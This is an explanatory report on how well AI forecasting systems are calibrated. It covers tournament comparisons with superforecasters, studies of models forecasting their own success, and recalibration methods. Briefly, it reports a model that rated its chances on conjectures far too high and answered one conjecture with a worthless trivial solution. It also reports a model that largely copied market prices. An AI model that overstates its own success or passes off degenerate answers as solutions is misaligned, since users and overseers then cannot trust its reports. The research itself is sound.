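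The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, including new dataset questions and questions that forecasters answer with quantiles rather than a single probability. As of early December, it had apparently not announced that the round had taken place. Good Judgment expects that the results of another single round would also go out of date. It would prefer a continuing competition in which forecasters can update their forecasts, with several time horizons and questions chosen by decision-makers.

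### Whether the systems add anything to the market price

GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market prices in its prompt, and its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement did not address whether the leading systems do the same.

Dominus's analysis partly addresses whether systems score well by copying market prices. Someone who submitted the price in the prompt on every market question would have an index of 70.9. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying can't account for its result. However, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.9 or lower. ForecastBench's own basic models had a median index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying it.

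Dominus's main finding is that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the market and none did better after correction for multiple tests. This comparison uses a stricter standard, the market price on the day the forecast was due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt. The 442 include many old models and models without search, so the count is weak evidence about the best systems.

The finding that none did better is weaker than it sounds. Dominus seems to have corrected for multiple comparisons separately in each direction. If so, an entry that was the only one to do better would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001. The smallest p-value that 2,000 resamples can give is 0.0005, so no entry could have passed on its own.

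Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two results can fairly be read without it because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the beginning. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July because of its high rank. The best of several hundred entries usually looks better than it is, and the August analysis probably included most of the data behind Cassi's rank.

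Good Judgment prefers a *Financial Times* backtest of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did about as well as the market, and it wrote in its rationale for the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters held their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so such a test has few independent outcomes. A single meeting is weak evidence, because if the true chance of a cut was 92%, a forecast of 100% would still have looked right 92% of the time.

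### What the tournaments reveal about calibration

The rankings measure accuracy, which combines calibration with discrimination, so a system could match the superforecasters' score through better discrimination even if it were poorly calibrated.

Nobody appears to have published a calibration curve for the leading 2026 tournament systems, either overall or by subject and horizon. The July announcement about ForecastBench doesn't include one. For the spring FutureEval season, Metaculus breaks down the comparison with professionals only by question type. The bot team scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on the nine multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numerical ones, but Metaculus warns that these samples are too small to rely on. The season's questions covered 17 subject categories, so the 99 shared questions average fewer than six per category, and all of them settled within about five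 months.

The closest available evidence on calibration is an analysis of FutureEval bots from the first half of 2025. Metaculus adjusted the bots' probabilities with a formula fitted to outcomes, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. Such an adjustment can improve the score only by improving calibration, so the gain corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. These bots were much weaker than those of 2026, and the average includes weak bots even for that period, so the leading systems may be considerably better calibrated now.

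*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* reports logarithmic scores by subject for four recent models, though outside any tournament. The models averaged 0.58 on climate, 0.62 on economics, 0.74 on commodities and 0.75 on companies, where lower is better. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.69, so the models did worse than that on commodities and companies. These scores do not separate calibration from discrimination, so they don't show how calibration itself varies by subject.

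Researchers have already measured the calibration of forecasts from human crowds and markets on a large scale. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened in all 12 subject areas, but they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

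A similar analysis of AI systems is now possible for horizons of up to a year. ForecastBench publishes its forecast files, and Dominus used 423,396 settled forecasts from them for the market comparison. Because dataset questions have fixed horizons and known sources, anyone could calculate calibration separately for, for example, conflict data at 30 days or economic data at one year. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, also publishes AI forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts by FutureSearch, Preseen and a third company, Mantic, and readers can filter them by horizon and by whether the question has settled.

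## Case studies of confidence on unfamiliar tasks

The best AI forecasters do about as well as top humans on ordinary tournament questions, but AI systems will give a probability for almost any question, including kinds on which nobody has scored them. When researchers checked models' predictions of their own success at research mathematics and long web searches, the probabilities were far too high. Forecasts of progress in AI have mostly been too low.

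### A model's forecasts of its own proofs

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using calculus. The model had to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two focused sessions. It gave each one a probability of success on 12 August 2026, then worked on them until 1 September with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. Success meant a complete proof or counterexample, verified with the proof checker Lean.

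Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 entries. Eight already had solutions when the model gave its probabilities, including two that it had found while preparing the list. The other five had faulty wording. For one of these, the model gave a correct but worthless answer by setting a parameter to zero, so that the equation no longer imposed any condition.

The model forecast an average 61.7% chance of success on the remaining 87, which implies about 54 successes. It solved 9, or 10.3%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 18.5%.

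| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have produced. In Murphy's decomposition over the five bands, miscalibration accounts for about 0.27 of the score, equivalent to a typical gap of 52 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The exclusions hardly changed the score, which was 0.346 for all 100 entries.

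The order of the forecasts was more informative. In 71.4% of the 702 possible pairs of a solved and an unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher probability, counting ties as half. This is equivalent to an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.5 for random ordering. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician deciding which conjectures to give the model first might therefore use the ranking and ignore the probabilities themselves. However, the differences between bands account for only about a tenth of the variance in outcomes.

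Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible simplification of a problem for a full proof. For example, it gave itself an 85% chance of success on a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities but couldn't prove that they held.

### How the choice of conjectures affects the result

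The request may have pushed the forecasts up. If the model knew of fewer than 100 suitable conjectures, it could complete the list only by overrating others. Nearly half of the forecasts were between 50% and 59%, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

A model that selects conjectures by its own estimates also tends to select those it has overrated. Suppose it considers 1,000 conjectures, each with a true chance of 10%, and its estimates are right on average but noisy. Every conjecture it rates above 50% is then overrated. This is still a calibration failure, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, even when only those are selected. But the results may not apply to conjectures that somebody else chooses, to famous problems, which the list left out, or to forecasts below 50%.

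The conjectures were not independent either. Two arguments produced five of the nine successes: one solved two related conjectures and the other solved three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related conjectures, the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance, so the ranking could be luck.

Dependence among the conjectures can't explain the overconfidence. Even if the 87 conjectures were only as informative as 29 independent ones, the upper end of the interval for the success rate would be only about 26%, far below the average forecast of 62%.

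Khaitan and colleagues also don't report how much work the model put into each conjecture. If it put more work into the ones it had ranked highly, its forecasts helped cause the successes they seemed to predict.

### Confidence halfway through a search

An agent can also be overconfident when it is halfway through a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on five open-weight models, whose internal probabilities researchers can inspect, on three sets of difficult questions. Two sets required finding obscure facts on the web, and the third tested expert knowledge. The agents could search and read web pages, and had to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

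Halfway through their runs, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.463, almost exactly the difference between those two averages, which implies the agents were overconfident in nearly every confidence bin. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.342.

Confidence measured halfway through a run also predicted success poorly, with an average AUC of about 0.60. The AUC was still below 0.70 when 90% of the steps were complete, then rose to 0.85 at the last step.

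Li, Yu and colleagues attribute this mainly to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence started at 70% and fell to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 95% after it found Francis L. Bartels, the right answer. The early ratings reflected searches that it soon abandoned. On the harder of the two web-search sets, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run.

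Agents changed direction less often on command-line programming tasks, where earlier commands leave lasting effects on files. AUCs halfway through these tasks were higher, at 0.66 to 0.78 for three models. This fits the explanation, though programming differs from web search in other ways.

The final rating is also easier to make, because the agent can check a finished answer against the question instead of forecasting whether a search will succeed. Li, Yu and colleagues found that, for a similar number of steps, restarting runs that ended with low confidence produced more correct answers than interrupting runs when confidence dropped midway.

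### Why forecasting one's own success is different

When a system forecasts its own success, the same abilities affect both the forecast and the outcome. This is not true when it forecasts the weather or an election, because its skill has no effect on the result. A model that misses a gap in a proof will probably also fail to account for that gap when it estimates its chance of success.

The probability of success also depends on how long the model may try. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which would be far too high a forecast for a single attempt. The time allowed is ambiguous in the conjecture study, because the request referred to one or two sessions while the original list was based on several weeks of work.

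A small change of wording can turn a question about a system's own success into one about the world. Other people solved three of the 87 conjectures after the model made its forecasts. Those three count as failures for the model, but they would have counted as "yes" if the question had been whether anyone would solve the conjecture.

Evaluators can often score a model's forecasts of its own success within hours or days, and they can repeat the same task many times. Developers therefore have little excuse for not testing these forecasts, though they would need to repeat the tests for each new model.

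### Forecasts of progress in AI

Alexander writes that both top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated AI progress. He says that techniques that work in other fields seem to fail for AI, but adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with what happened. All four forecasts in this table were for the end of 2026:

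| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

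All four forecasts were far too low, but the errors probably aren't independent. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the new trend and a return to the old one. A single mistake about the trend could have caused all four errors.

The review's timing also made underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Todd published it in October, when a forecast of a rising quantity for the end of December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Scoring only the questions that settle early creates the same bias. Still, the timing can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath.

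These forecasts came from people, so they are only indirect evidence about AI forecasters. They also cover only part of what "AI progress" might mean. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with a good record of predicting AI's technical progress have a worse record on its politics and economics. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions from 2021. Its technical claims mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

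### The 5% forecast about the Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Alexander attributes the 5% forecast to "top human and AI superforecasters" in the summer of 2026 and describes the event as AI solving one of the problems "this year". He doesn't give the exact wording of the question, so it isn't clear what would have counted as solving a problem.

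The rules for resolving a question can strongly affect forecasts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP, unrelated to the forecasting method of the same name) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by various dates. Both groups had medians of about 20% for 2030. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counted only once the Clay Institute had recognised it, at least two years after publication. He gave a 2% chance for 2027, mostly because of this rule, and 40% for 2030.

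Under Mayland's reading, a solution published in 2026 can't count until 2028. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off". If he was answering the panel's question, the event he thought unlikely probably won't happen by the deadline.

By September, AI had solved a Millennium problem, in the ordinary sense of the word "solved". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November. On 3 December, Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) noted that nobody had yet received the prize money for these solutions.

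The Riemann proof didn't add a second miss, because the forecast was about whether AI would solve at least one problem, which had already happened. Even separate forecasts for each problem would not have been independent. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of trying one new model on all the open Millennium problems at once. A single jump in ability could have settled several forecasts together.

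### What one surprising outcome can establish

One outcome can be evidence that a forecaster is miscalibrated, but its strength depends on how much more likely the outcome would be if the forecaster were miscalibrated. Suppose an event had a 5% chance of happening if a group of forecasters is calibrated on AI progress and a 30% chance if they systematically underestimate it, which makes the event six times as likely in the second case. If the event happens, someone who had put the chance of systematic underestimation at 20% should raise it to 60%, while someone who had put it at 1% should raise it only to about 6%.

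If an event forecast at 5% happens, that single outcome can favor another explanation over the forecast by at most 20 to 1, because even an explanation that made the event certain would make it only 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely. The outcome is also weak evidence of what the right forecast would have been, since it favors a true chance of 90% over one of 30% by only 3 to 1.

This reasoning assumes that someone chose which forecast to check before knowing the outcome. A calibrated forecaster who makes 40 independent forecasts of 5% has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the events happen. A critic could then cite that event to make the forecaster look foolish. Alexander gave his example after the outcome, to illustrate underestimation, so it deserves less weight than a forecast chosen in advance.

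The outcome shows that AI can now solve at least some Millennium problems, so forecasters should no longer use the base rate of zero from before September 2026, even if the original 5% forecast was reasonable on the evidence then available.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer such forecasts. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's account. The experts Alexander spoke to thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether they were better than an average smart person. The institute expects better measurements within a few months.

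Conditional forecasts are slow to test because an evaluator can score them only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of happening, an evaluator would need about 860 questions to get the 86 scored forecasts needed to tell 90% from 80%.

Even a calibrated conditional forecast may not answer the question a policymaker cares about. Alexander points out that a bad economy could help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad before the election, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is bad and 40% if it is good. Suppose also that, whoever wins, the chance of a bad economy the following year is 60% if it was bad before the election and 20% if it was good. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy are then 47% if the Democrats win and 30% if they lose, even though the election result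 has no effect on the economy.

A system can try to remove this distortion by forecasting separately for each prior state of the economy. If ten yes-or-no factors describe that state, there are 1,024 combinations to forecast, which would be impractical for human forecasters but might be feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method also can't correct for factors the system leaves out.

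The institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, which they cannot do with an election. They can then compare a single forecast with how often the outcome occurred. The results will be useful for real policy questions only if the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting are similar in the game and in the world, which nobody has yet shown.

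## Correcting confidence with records from other questions or systems

A system with only ten scored forecasts on conditional questions may have a thousand on ordinary questions, or its previous version may have that many. A developer can use these related records to estimate how the system's probabilities usually go wrong, then adjust new forecasts to correct for it. This adjustment, called recalibration, helps only if the errors in the new forecasts resemble those in the related records.

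### Platt scaling

The most common method, Platt scaling, turns a stated probability p into a corrected probability p′ by adjusting its log-odds:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p,

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant a raises or lowers every forecast. A slope b between 0 and 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and a slope above 1 makes them more extreme. The developer chooses the a and b that give the best logarithmic score on past forecasts.

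The overconfident system's forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% came true 16%, 50% and 80% of the time. The best fit to its 100 outcomes is about a = −0.20 and b = 0.68. A forecast of 90% has log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20. The corrected log-odds are −0.20 + 0.68 × 2.20, or about 1.29, which is a probability of 78%. The same calculation changes 10% to 16% and 60% to 52%.

On those 100 questions the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.181 to 0.174, but this overstates the improvement because a and b were fitted to the same outcomes. The 95% interval for b runs from about 0.4 to just under 1, so the system might need a much stronger correction or almost none. The correction leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so the AUC stays at 0.78.

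### A separate offset for each source

One formula for every question assumes that the system errs in the same way on all of them. The hierarchical form of Platt scaling relaxes this by adding an offset δₛ for each source of questions s:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p + δₛ

When fitting the formula, the developer adds λδₛ² for each source to the total logarithmic penalty, so a source gets a large offset only if many outcomes support it.

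Suppose the common correction puts every forecast for one source at 50%, but 70% of the events happen. With λ = 1, the offset raises the forecasts to only 61% after ten outcomes and to 68% after 100. A source with no outcomes has an offset of zero, so a system can use the common correction on a new source from the first day.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried both forms on a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. (This Murphy is a computer scientist, not the meteorologist who decomposed the Brier score.) At each of up to ten steps, the system's language model chooses a search or another tool and rewrites a structured summary of its beliefs. The summary contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. The system does five independent runs and averages the resulting probabilities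 on the log-odds scale.

The name is imprecise because the model revises its probability by judgment, not by Bayes' rule. When Murphy replaced these judgments with an explicit Bayesian calculation on the same evidence, the best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for the original.

The main test was a backtest on 400 ForecastBench questions from the autumn of 2025. To limit leakage, the system filtered search results by date, used a second model to remove pages with later information, cut off data series at the forecast date and blocked sites that might show the answer. In an audit of 2,272 search results, another model flagged 341 as leaks. The filter had already removed 320 of these, along with 577 results that the auditing model had not flagged. The remaining 21 leaks were about 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions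 on which it had searched the web. A correction fitted to forecasts with leaks may be wrong for live questions.

Murphy's system scored 73.3 overall with Gemini 3.1 Pro as its main model, compared with 70.8 for Cassi's system and 69.9 for a baseline that used market prices and base rates but no language model. The comparison with Cassi's system probably favors Murphy's, because Cassi submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known.

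Recalibration brought no statistically clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary results for Kimi K2.5, plain Platt scaling added 0.7 points to the Brier Index when the model was given market prices and 1.5 when it was not. The hierarchical form added 1.0 and 1.8 points, respectively. These gains may be overstated because Murphy tested each forecast with a formula fitted to all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question at a different horizon.

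Murphy reports overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics. The hierarchical form can't correct both, even with more data, because an offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction. Making one source's forecasts less extreme and another's more extreme would require a separate slope for each source, and more outcomes to estimate the slopes.

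### Learning from human forecasts

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, by Dai and colleagues, is a small language model that corrects another model's forecasts. Each settled question provides only one outcome, so the calibrator also learns from people's forecasts, which are recorded for many questions. It takes a question and the other model's forecast and returns a distribution over the event's probability. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the spread indicates how uncertain the correction is.

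The basic ingredient is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but the first expresses more confidence in that figure, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points rather than 20. The calibrator can't learn which to choose from outcomes alone, because a single "yes" has the same probability under both. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. For Metaculus they used individual users' forecasts, and for Polymarket, which doesn't have these, they used the range of prices over the market's life.

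They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions that settled before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that settled from August 2025 to January 2026. These are the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4:

| Method | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |

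Platt scaling, which fits only two parameters, achieved most of the improvement by correcting calibration. The calibrator could also improve discrimination, because it takes the question as input and can adjust two forecasts of 70% differently. Using human forecasts improved results a little more for Claude but left the ECE practically unchanged for Qwen3-32B.

The average human forecast on the test questions had a Brier score of 0.061, far better than any corrected model's. The comparison favors the human forecasts, since Polymarket prices include news that arrived after a question opened. Still, if a live human forecast exists, using it directly may help more than correcting a model.

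The calibrator's spread was larger on questions where its forecasts had larger errors, while the models' self-reported confidence was a much noisier indicator of error. Part of this result is automatic because, for a given α + β, a Beta distribution is widest when its mean is 50%, which is also where a calibrated forecast has the largest expected squared error. As with the football models' confidence ratings, a fair test would compare questions with the same corrected forecast.

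### Starting from the results of other systems

A new system may have no record at all on a kind of task when other systems have long ones. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used such records to predict how often an AI system would succeed on an unfamiliar benchmark. They set a starting estimate m from public evaluation results and gave it the weight of two observations. After s successes in n attempts, the estimate becomes

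(2m + s)/(2 + n).

When m = 0.5, the formula is Laplace's rule of succession. It would have helped the model that predicted it would solve 62% of its chosen conjectures. If that model had tried ten and solved one, the formula would have given it an estimate of (1.24 + 1)/12, or about 19%, for the next.

In a competition, the method averaged a Brier score of 0.188 across tests with 0 to 31 observed results, compared with 0.25 for a constant 50%. But the public record contributed almost nothing. On 79 public combinations of system and benchmark, the average score was 0.2003 when the method started from the fitted estimate and 0.1996 when it started from 0.5. Before any results came in, the fitted estimate scored 0.253, slightly worse than a constant 50%, even though it drew on 17.7 million responses. For 46 of the 79 combinations, there was no suitable record of the same model on other benchmarks,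 so the method fell back on a general average, which was close to 50%.

The low weight on the prior protected the method from a poor starting point. When Ergun and colleagues gave the public record the weight of 32 observations instead of two, the average score worsened from 0.200 to 0.229. A record from other systems is therefore a reasonable starting point if a few of the system's own results can outweigh it. A developer of a forecasting system would have to find the right weight again, because success on benchmarks is a different quantity from calibration on world events.

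### Corrections that did not help

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested several corrections on ForecastBench forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. One was Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = √3, the values from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster. This formula turns 80% into 92%, which suits a system whose forecasts stay too close to 50%. On these forecasts, it worsened the Brier score by 1.7%.

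Another was James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards their average. For each question, a language model wrote a group of related ones, such as the opposite event and stricter or looser versions. The correction then pulled each forecast towards its group's mean, more strongly when repeated runs disagreed. It lowered the Brier score by only 0.9%, perhaps because of how the groups were chosen. A 90% forecast and the matching 10% forecast for the opposite event average 50%, and there's no reason to pull either towards 50%. The result is therefore weaker evidence against shrinking forecasts for truly similar events, although Murphy's tuning procedure also set shrinkage to zero.

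A model trained to read the reasoning behind all the forecasts in a group did much better, lowering the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score fell by only 2.7%. Related questions seem to help mainly through the evidence gathered for them, which a formula that uses only probabilities leaves out. Averaging ten runs of the original question lowered the score by 6.6%, which was not significantly different from 9.3%.

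A correction can also remove a model's influence. In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, Mohanty (2026) had a language model read each day's headlines and rate their importance for American stocks from 0 to 100. A formula combined this rating with a measure of expected volatility from option prices to forecast the next day's risk for two stock funds. Mohanty fitted the formula to 250 trading days in 2022 and did not allow the rating a negative weight, assuming that important news should not lower risk. The best-fitting weight was zero for all four forecasts, so 856 ratings from later years could not affect the results.

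When Mohanty allowed negative weights, all four became negative, but forecasts for the later data did not improve after correction for multiple comparisons. There may have been little useful signal to lose once the formula included the option prices. Platt scaling can fail in the same way if its slope, b, comes out at zero, because every forecast then becomes the same number.

Mohanty proposes checking for this before paying for more model output. Without needing new outcomes, the developer can enter low, middle and high values of the model's rating into the fitted formula and see whether the forecast changes enough to matter.

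### Confidence inside the model

All these methods start from the probability a model writes down. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) instead trained probes on the internal states of a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether its answer to an open-ended question about the future would be right. On 3,020 test answers, the probe's ECE was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's written confidence. When the written confidence was around 93%, only 70% of the answers were right.

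The probe was no better than the written confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.756 against 0.758), so its advantage was only in calibration. The calibration gap was larger for two general-purpose models, at 0.054 for the probe against 0.287 for the written confidence with GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 with GLM-4.5-Air. It was smaller on questions from news sources outside the training set, at 0.064 against 0.089 on a set about sport and 0.140 against 0.178 on a set from Al Jazeera.

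The comparison favors the probes, because they learned from thousands of scored answers while the written confidence was not corrected. Platt scaling fitted to the same answers might have removed much of the difference. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues compared probes with corrected alternatives. The probe had a much lower ECE for one model (0.083 against 0.270), but corrected written confidence had the lower ECE for a model trained to state its confidence well (0.125 against 0.143).

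A probe still needs a record to learn from. The probes for the GLM models were trained on 11,835 attempts at 3,945 settled questions. A probe is also tied to the internal states of one model, so the developer would normally have to train a new probe for the model's next version.

### When a record still applies

**Model versions.** Further training can substantially change a model's calibration while improving its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, this training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and the ECE by 13.1 points. The smaller Qwen3 model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. A correction fitted to the earlier version would have left most of the later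 version's overconfidence in place.

Changing only the prompt can also affect a model's confidence and calibration. Putting the questions to the same trained models in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of ECE. The models also stated confidence about 18 points higher, on average, when the conversation presented an answer as their own instead of the user's. These were knowledge questions, so the size of the effect on forecasts is unknown. But a developer who changes the model, the prompt or the way of asking for a probability should treat the old correction as a guess until new outcomes support it.

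Dai and colleagues report separate results for a change of period and a change of source. This table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for forecasts by Qwen3-32B. All the corrections were learned from earlier Metaculus and Polymarket questions. Isotonic regression is similar to Platt scaling but more flexible, and it fits a rising series of steps.

| Method | Later questions, same platforms | Kalshi questions |
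|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.079 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.040 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.046 | 0.059 |

The simple corrections still worked on the same platforms a few months later but made calibration worse on Kalshi. A difference in base rates is a likely cause. The uncorrected forecasts had nearly the same AUC on both sets, but their Brier score was 0.158 on the first and 0.238 on Kalshi, which suggests that Kalshi outcomes were much more evenly split between "yes" and "no". A formula fitted to lower forecasts where few events happen would lower Kalshi forecasts too far. The calibrator may have worked better because it takes each question's text as input.

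**Periods.** A correction can also stop working over time, even if the system and the subject stay the same. Medical researchers call this calibration drift. Suppose a hospital's risk model is well calibrated, and then a better treatment halves every patient's odds of dying. The model still ranks patients correctly, but only 11% of those it rates at 20% now die. A new constant of a = ln 0.5, or −0.69, would fix this, but the hospital needs enough new patient outcomes to estimate it. The drift was less regular in the euro-area inflation forecasts that Grob and colleagues tested, which were well calibrated for years but became much too narrow when inflation surged.

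A correction for an AI system's year-ahead forecasts can't be fitted until the outcomes are known a year later. By then, the developer has probably replaced the model, and the world may have changed too.

### Trying the correction on new subjects and later dates

Before relying on a correction, a developer should test it on a subject and a later period that were not used to fit it. For example, the developer could fit a and b to questions on economics and politics that settled by June 2026, then apply them to science questions from the following months. Testing the old subjects in the new period as well would show whether a failure came from the subject or the date. Forecasts that depend on the same event, including those at different horizons, must all go in either the fitting set or the test set.

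The test should compare corrected and uncorrected forecasts on the same questions, using the Brier score as well as ECE, because a correction that changes every forecast to the base rate could score well on ECE alone.

Showing that a correction improves the score takes more data than detecting the original error. Suppose a system forecasts 90%, a correction lowers this to 80%, and the events happen 80% of the time. The correction lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01 per question, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. Detecting the improvement with 80% power takes (2.8 × 0.08/0.01)², or about 500 independent forecasts, compared with the 86 needed to detect that 90% is wrong. More are needed because the correction scores better only when the true rate is below 85%, so the test has to distinguish 80% from 85% rather than from 90%.

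Few systems have 500 independent forecasts near 90% on one new subject. Until a system does, its developer can record the original and corrected probabilities for every new question, along with the version of the correction formula. This takes almost no effort, and each outcome then helps the developer decide which of the two probabilities to report.

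## Setting stated uncertainty when there is no record

A developer who logs every forecast for later correction still has to report probabilities before any relevant results are available. Suppose that in December 2026 a user asks an AI system whether a national parliament will pass a particular bill by 30 June 2027. The system gives an 80% chance, but none of its settled forecasts are about legislation. The developer could report the 80% unchanged, replace it with a base rate or report a number in between, but has no results on similar questions to help with the choice.

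### What a short record can support

Even a perfect short record supports less than one might expect. Suppose the system had made 20 independent, near-certain forecasts about legislation, and all 20 events had happened. If such events really happen at a rate *r*, the chance of 20 out of 20 is *r*²⁰, which is 5% when *r* is about 0.861. The 95% lower bound on the rate is therefore 86%. (The interval given earlier for the same record starts at 83% because it is two-sided.)

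The same equation gives the unbroken run of successes needed to support a higher rate:

| Success rate to support | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 86% | 20 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Showing a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials if none fail and 473 if one fails. With no trials, *r*⁰ is 1 for every success rate *r*, so the data rule out no rate. The lower bound is therefore zero, and any higher figure depends on an assumption.

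A lower bound is also a poor forecast because it is deliberately pessimistic. After 20 successes, an 86% forecast for the next event would probably be too low. To turn a record into a forecast, the developer needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the success rate, chosen before seeing the results.

### Four kinds of prior assumption

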